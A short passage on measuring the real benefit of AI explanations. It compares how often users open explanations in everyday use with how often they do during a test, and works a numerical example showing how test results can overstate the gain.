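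A better check is to record, with users' permission, how often they open explanations in the weeks before the test. Suppose they open 10% of explanations in everyday use and 60% during the test, and reading one raises their accuracy by 10 percentage points. The test would show an average gain of 6 points, but the gain in everyday use would be closer to 1. This adjustment is approximate because someone who opens an explanation in everyday use may already suspect the answer is wrong and read it more closely than a test participant would.
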